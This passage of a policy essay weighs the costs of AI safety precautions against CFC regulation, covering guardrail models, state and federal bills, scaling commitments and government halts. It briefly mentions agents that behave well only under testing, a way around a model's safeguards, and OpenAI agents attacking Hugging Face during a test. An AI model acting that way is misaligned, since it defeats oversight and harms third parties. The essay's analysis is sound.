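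It is also unknown how much developers would lose by switching to a substitute. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but it bases this on its mathematical argument, not on a comparison with existing models. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most designs with built-in safety guarantees differ greatly from the standard recipe for training the best models, so developers may not be able to reuse much of what they know.

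In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says he wants to prove the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of frontier models. He thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A developer might therefore have to pay for two frontier models instead of one, and improve the guardrail every time it improved the agent, whereas the CFC substitute HFC-134a never had to keep up with better CFCs.

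### Could a rule create the market?

Nothing yet requires a company to buy a safer AI that costs more or does less. DuPont had the same problem with its CFC substitutes, and it backed a treaty partly because customers would not pay for them without one.

A rule might have a similar effect here. Governments could, for example, require an independent guardrail on any agent that controls a power grid or handles patients' records. Strict liability of the kind Aguirre suggests could work less directly, by giving insurers a reason to ask for a guardrail. Few companies can train frontier models, so regulators would have only a few producers to deal with, as they did with CFCs.

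Many customers could probably afford a guardrail that doubles an agent's computing bill. If the agent does $500 worth of work using $20 of computing, the guardrail would reduce the customer's gain from $480 to $460. A rule that allowed only tools would cost far more if a person then had to spend several hours on the same work.

Regulators could measure whether a CFC substitute was safer by estimating how much ozone a kilogram of it would destroy compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. The Montreal Protocol lists this figure for every chemical it controls for depleting ozone. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much a guardrail reduces the danger of an AI agent. A government could require a guardrail to pass tests, but the most worrying agents may behave well during tests.

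A ban on AI agents would also be harder to define than a ban on CFCs. A CFC is the same molecule whoever uses it, but the same AI model can be a tool for one customer and an agent for another. Governments would therefore have to police what customers do with models, as well as what a few producers sell. They could start with the uses where agents do the most harm or matter least, as American regulators started with spray cans. But buyers want general-purpose AI for thousands of different jobs, and the jobs that a tool does badly may be the ones they value most.

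Finally, just as HFCs spared the ozone layer but warmed the planet, a safer AI could create a new hazard. A very accurate Predictor with no goals would be just as useful to someone planning a fraud or a weapon as to a doctor, unless its owner withheld the dangerous answers. Whoever controlled it could gain great power over people who lacked anything similar. Companies that trusted a guardrail might also give agents work they would otherwise have kept for people, so any failure would do more damage.

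## Have the AI safety rules adopted so far been the cheap ones?

Nobody yet sells a safer product that does everything frontier AI does, so governments that want precaution must choose among measures that apply to the developers of existing models. These measures range from publishing a safety policy, which takes some staff time, to stopping work. American legislators have mostly required cheap measures, but the European Union has required some moderately expensive ones, and American national security officials have imposed some very expensive ones.

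### What each precaution costs

The table runs roughly from the cheapest precaution to the most expensive.

| Precaution | What the developer gives up | Known figures | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety policy | Staff time | Sixteen companies promised one in May 2024, before any law required it | California; New York from 2027 |
| Reporting incidents | Staff time and some embarrassment | Deadline of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | California, New York, the EU |
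| Testing before release | Staff, computing and time | More than six months for GPT-4; days for some later models | The EU; California requires only a summary of risk assessments |
| Safeguards against misuse | Computing, and customers whom the safeguards wrongly refuse | 23.7% more computing in an early system, about 1% in a later one | The EU |
| Strong security | Money, and convenience for researchers | No official estimate | The EU, to an "adequate" level |
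| Licence | Time, and control over the release date | No official estimate | China, for public chatbots, mainly to control content |
| Halt | The model's income and benefits | Up to $38 million a day for Anthropic | No safety law |

The figure for a halt comes from February 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $14 billion a year. It is an upper limit, because a company that withdrew one model could still sell others.

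The cost of testing depends mostly on how long it delays the release, because testers' salaries are small compared with the postponed sales. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some testers only days. If a model would earn $5 billion a year, a six-month delay postpones $2.5 billion of sales, while a two-week delay postpones about $190 million.

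Safeguards against misuse have become much cheaper. In January 2025 Anthropic's researchers described classifiers, which are smaller models that watch a chatbot's conversations and block help with things like chemical weapons. In their tests, attempts to trick the chatbot succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The first version needed 23.7% more computing, which adds $4.74 to a task that uses $20 of computing. The version Anthropic described a year later needed about 1% more, or 20 cents on the same task. Anthropic had promised to install strong safeguards before releasing models that might help people make such weapons, so its rule probably prompted some of this work.

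### California's two attempts

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire independent auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power would have had to verify their customers' identities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

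A year later he signed SB 53, which had the same sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and report serious incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. It leaves out the shutdown duty, the customer checks and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

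Penalties shrank as well. For a violation that caused harm, SB 1047 allowed a first fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. That maximum was at least $10 million for any model the bill covered. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 40 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the February rate.

The legislature kept the cheapest duties and dropped the expensive ones, as the stringency claim predicts. Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were only partly about cost, though. He objected that SB 1047 singled out large models when small ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also warned that it could hold back useful innovation. OpenAI had opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow progress and drive engineers out of the state. Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of the amended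 bill probably outweighed its costs.

SB 53 is stricter than it looks in one respect, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own published framework. This makes a voluntary promise partly binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

### New York and Europe

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to remove the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

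Hochul's stated reason was to give the leading technology states a common standard. That is partly a cost argument, since a developer can use much of the same paperwork for two similar laws. But New York could also have had a common standard by persuading California to adopt the stricter rule, which would have been politically harder than copying the weaker one.

The European Union's AI Act is harder to explain by cost. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU has kept those duties but postponed the rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and lending from August 2026 to December 2027. It gave makers of regulated products such as medical devices until August 2028.

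The postponed duties were not especially expensive by the European Commission's estimate. For a system costing €170,000, it expected compliance to cost €6,000–7,000 and checks by an outside body another €3,000–7,500, which together come to at most about 8.5% of the price. The Commission delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, but also to reduce the burden on business.

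Who pays may explain this better than the total cost does. Nearly all the companies that train the largest models are American or Chinese, while thousands of European companies make or use AI for hiring and lending. European governments were similarly strict about growing genetically modified crops but lenient about importing them as animal feed, which their own farmers needed.

### Two bills before Congress

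The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026 with Democratic and Republican cosponsors. He wanted to protect Americans from catastrophe "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September.

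The bill would license evaluators, not developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator, who could see its records at any time. If the evaluator cost $50 million a year, that would be only 1.5% of the $3.3 billion a year that a company just meeting the spending threshold would average on AI.

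The expensive part of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a fresh finding of danger.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. It would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same thresholds, and neither bill would require developers to get a licence. They differ in how easily the government could act:

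| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a federal licence | Register, and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | A federal court, at the Secretary's request |
| How long a block lasts | 45 or 90 days, renewable on a new finding | Up to the court |
| State laws on catastrophic AI risk | Overrides most of them | Overrides most of them, and stops states from suspending a model on these grounds |

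*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a provision that would require courts to weigh the burden of precaution. Before blocking a model, a court would have to consider the harm to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. A judge who followed the text literally would weigh only the harm of blocking the model, although the government would already have had to show that the danger was real.

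Anthropic defended the draft without mentioning cost. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, said the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and that the draft left out Anthropic's newest ideas because the company was still working out how to write them into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defence and rejects it, arguing that the government must be able to withdraw a dangerous model before arguing about it. Anthropic promised to revise the section on state laws.

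Hashim thinks the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on what happens when a model escapes its developer's controls. Good security is expensive, so Anthropic was not just choosing the cheapest rules. It accepted more compliance costs, which it could plan for, but opposed giving an outside body the power to stop its sales. Another possible reason for that opposition is that the US government had already stopped its sales once, in June 2026.

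### Promises to stop at a danger threshold

A *conditional commitment* is an agreement now to take a costly step later if certain evidence appears. It can help people who disagree about a danger accept the same rule. Suppose a company promises to halt for six months, at a cost of $5 billion, if a model fails a safety test. An executive who thinks there is a 2% chance of failure expects the promise to cost $100 million. A colleague who puts the chance at 40% expects it to cost $2 billion but also thinks the protection is badly needed, so both might sign. If the model fails the test, the halt still costs the full $5 billion.

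The recombinant DNA rules were also conditional, but they started strict and loosened as evidence of safety arrived, and the biologists bound by them wanted that evidence. An AI company would lose billions if evidence triggered a halt, so it has a reason to doubt the test, raise the threshold or rewrite the promise.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a much narrower promise to delay development if it had a significant lead over its rivals and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, too, a team that is careful alone halves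 its score and hardly reduces the danger.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of any model that was still a "critical" risk after safeguards. The April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. For critical capabilities, OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

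Two triggers have since been met. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon. It released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy required. About a week earlier, it had narrowed its security standard to exclude some attacks by employees. Anthropic mostly kept its promise, but the safeguards were ready, so it did not have to delay the release.

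OpenAI reached a more serious threshold in September 2026, when it said that its Astra model had "critical" cybersecurity ability. It still planned a broad release, with the strongest cyber abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If OpenAI had already decided what safeguards a critical model needed, the plan was consistent with its 2025 promise. The 2023 version would have allowed the release only if the safeguards had lowered the risk to "medium", two levels below critical. OpenAI gave up some early sales of the model's most dangerous features, but it did not withhold the model.

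The same month, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). But the only step he committed his company to take alone was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The limits on speed would depend on agreement among companies, some of it legally difficult without government help, and then among countries. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He did not tie that promise to any test result.

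Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed limits. An agreed slowdown tends to suit the leader. But OpenAI's Sam Altman also welcomed the proposal, even though a company that is behind has less to gain from it. Agreeing in principle required no sacrifice from either company.

Legal penalties could make such promises harder to break. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. A company earning $38 million a day from the model could pay a single daily fine and still make money, although deliberate defiance would also be a crime. In 1988, DuPont kept its conditional promise to stop making CFCs, but by then a treaty bound its rivals and it expected to sell substitutes.

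### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the US government asked for a much narrower pause. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects internet traffic. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit any later work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

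VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that the models had not broken encryption, but the companies thought the models plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company paused. Liberal TR Haber's *US Spy Agency Pressed Big AI Labs to Pause Cryptography Probing* (2026) reports that they did, but neither company has confirmed it.

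Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced no pause in the joint statement they published on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models and decided not to publish their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes based on different mathematics, by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

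Cost alone doesn't explain this case. Few customers, if any, buy an AI model mainly to find flaws in encryption, so pausing the research would probably have cost the companies little income. Changing their encryption early may well cost more. For comparison, in 2024 the White House estimated that moving civilian federal agencies to the new encryption would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years.

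The companies argued instead that a pause would reduce safety, because testing models before release shows what they can do, and finding a weakness early gives defenders time to replace the code. They added that laboratories outside the United States were also doing this research, so stopping would not keep others from finding the same flaws. The argument is reasonable because a good substitute for the weak codes already exists and the main problem is getting people to switch. But the research also creates secrets that a spy would want to steal, and the companies would find it hard to prove that nobody had stolen them.

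The statement also doesn't rule out that they paused privately for a while. If so, the government obtained a cheap precaution by asking quietly, much as Berg's committee did among biologists with its 1974 letter.

### Expensive rules that governments adopted anyway

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, mainly to keep them from the Chinese military. The rule was a precaution against uses that had not yet done proven harm, and it was expensive for the sellers. In April 2025 the government extended the limits to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. It also lost $2.5 billion of sales that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion in the next. China had provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue the year before, whereas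 CFCs provided about 2% of DuPont's.

That is strong evidence against the necessity claim if cost means the cost to the companies affected. Nvidia lost less on its most advanced chips than it appeared to, because other customers were waiting to buy them, but the H20 had no such market. The cost still seems to have affected how long the limits lasted. In the summer of 2025 the government agreed to allow H20 sales again in return for 15% of the revenue, and that December it agreed to allow sales of a much more powerful chip, the H200, for 25%.

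In June 2026, the US government used the same kind of power on AI models when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and found that the method exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that Anthropic called the order disproportionate.

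Officials halted the use of two frontier models without proof of serious harm, and a halt is the most expensive kind of precaution in the ranking. VandeHei reports that the administration has also privately rejected or pulled back several other models. If that is right, the public record makes American AI rules look cheaper than they are, because the published laws are mild and the expensive interventions are mostly secret.

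Officials could act this way because they already had the legal power. There was no vote for the companies to lobby against, and in June they had no warning. A new safety law has to get through months of debate, during which the companies that would pay for it can explain exactly what they would lose. The cost of a precaution therefore probably matters more to legislators than to officials acting under existing laws. The FRONTIER Act would change this by making the Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

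### Other explanations for mild laws

Legislators might have chosen mild laws because they doubted the danger. The catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed were hypothetical in 2024, and Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. If doubt was the main obstacle, stronger evidence should bring stricter rules. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Amodei cited the attack as one of two reasons for slowing down, and Hashim sees it and other incidents as an opening for stronger laws. The proposals had not become law by early December, so it's too soon to tell whether stricter rules will follow.

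Lobbying is another explanation, and it overlaps with cost. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others announced a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured lighter AI rules. The fund soon campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Wilson's theory predicts such opposition when a rule's costs fall on a few companies. But the industry was divided: in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting safety rules.

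Opposition from Washington also kept state laws mild. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A draft federal bill in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A governor who expected a lawsuit had a reason to sign a modest law, regardless of what it would cost developers. Supporters of federal control also argue that following fifty different laws would be expensive, but that is a reason to have one rule and does not show how strict it should be.

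The precautions that cost companies more also tend to give the government more power. A published policy gives officials information, while a licence or a halt lets them decide whether a company may operate. People who distrust regulators would therefore reject the same precautions as people who worry about the expense. The argument over Anthropic's draft was largely about this power. The two sides disagreed strongly about whether a judge or a cabinet secretary should order a 90-day halt, although it would cost a company the same either way.
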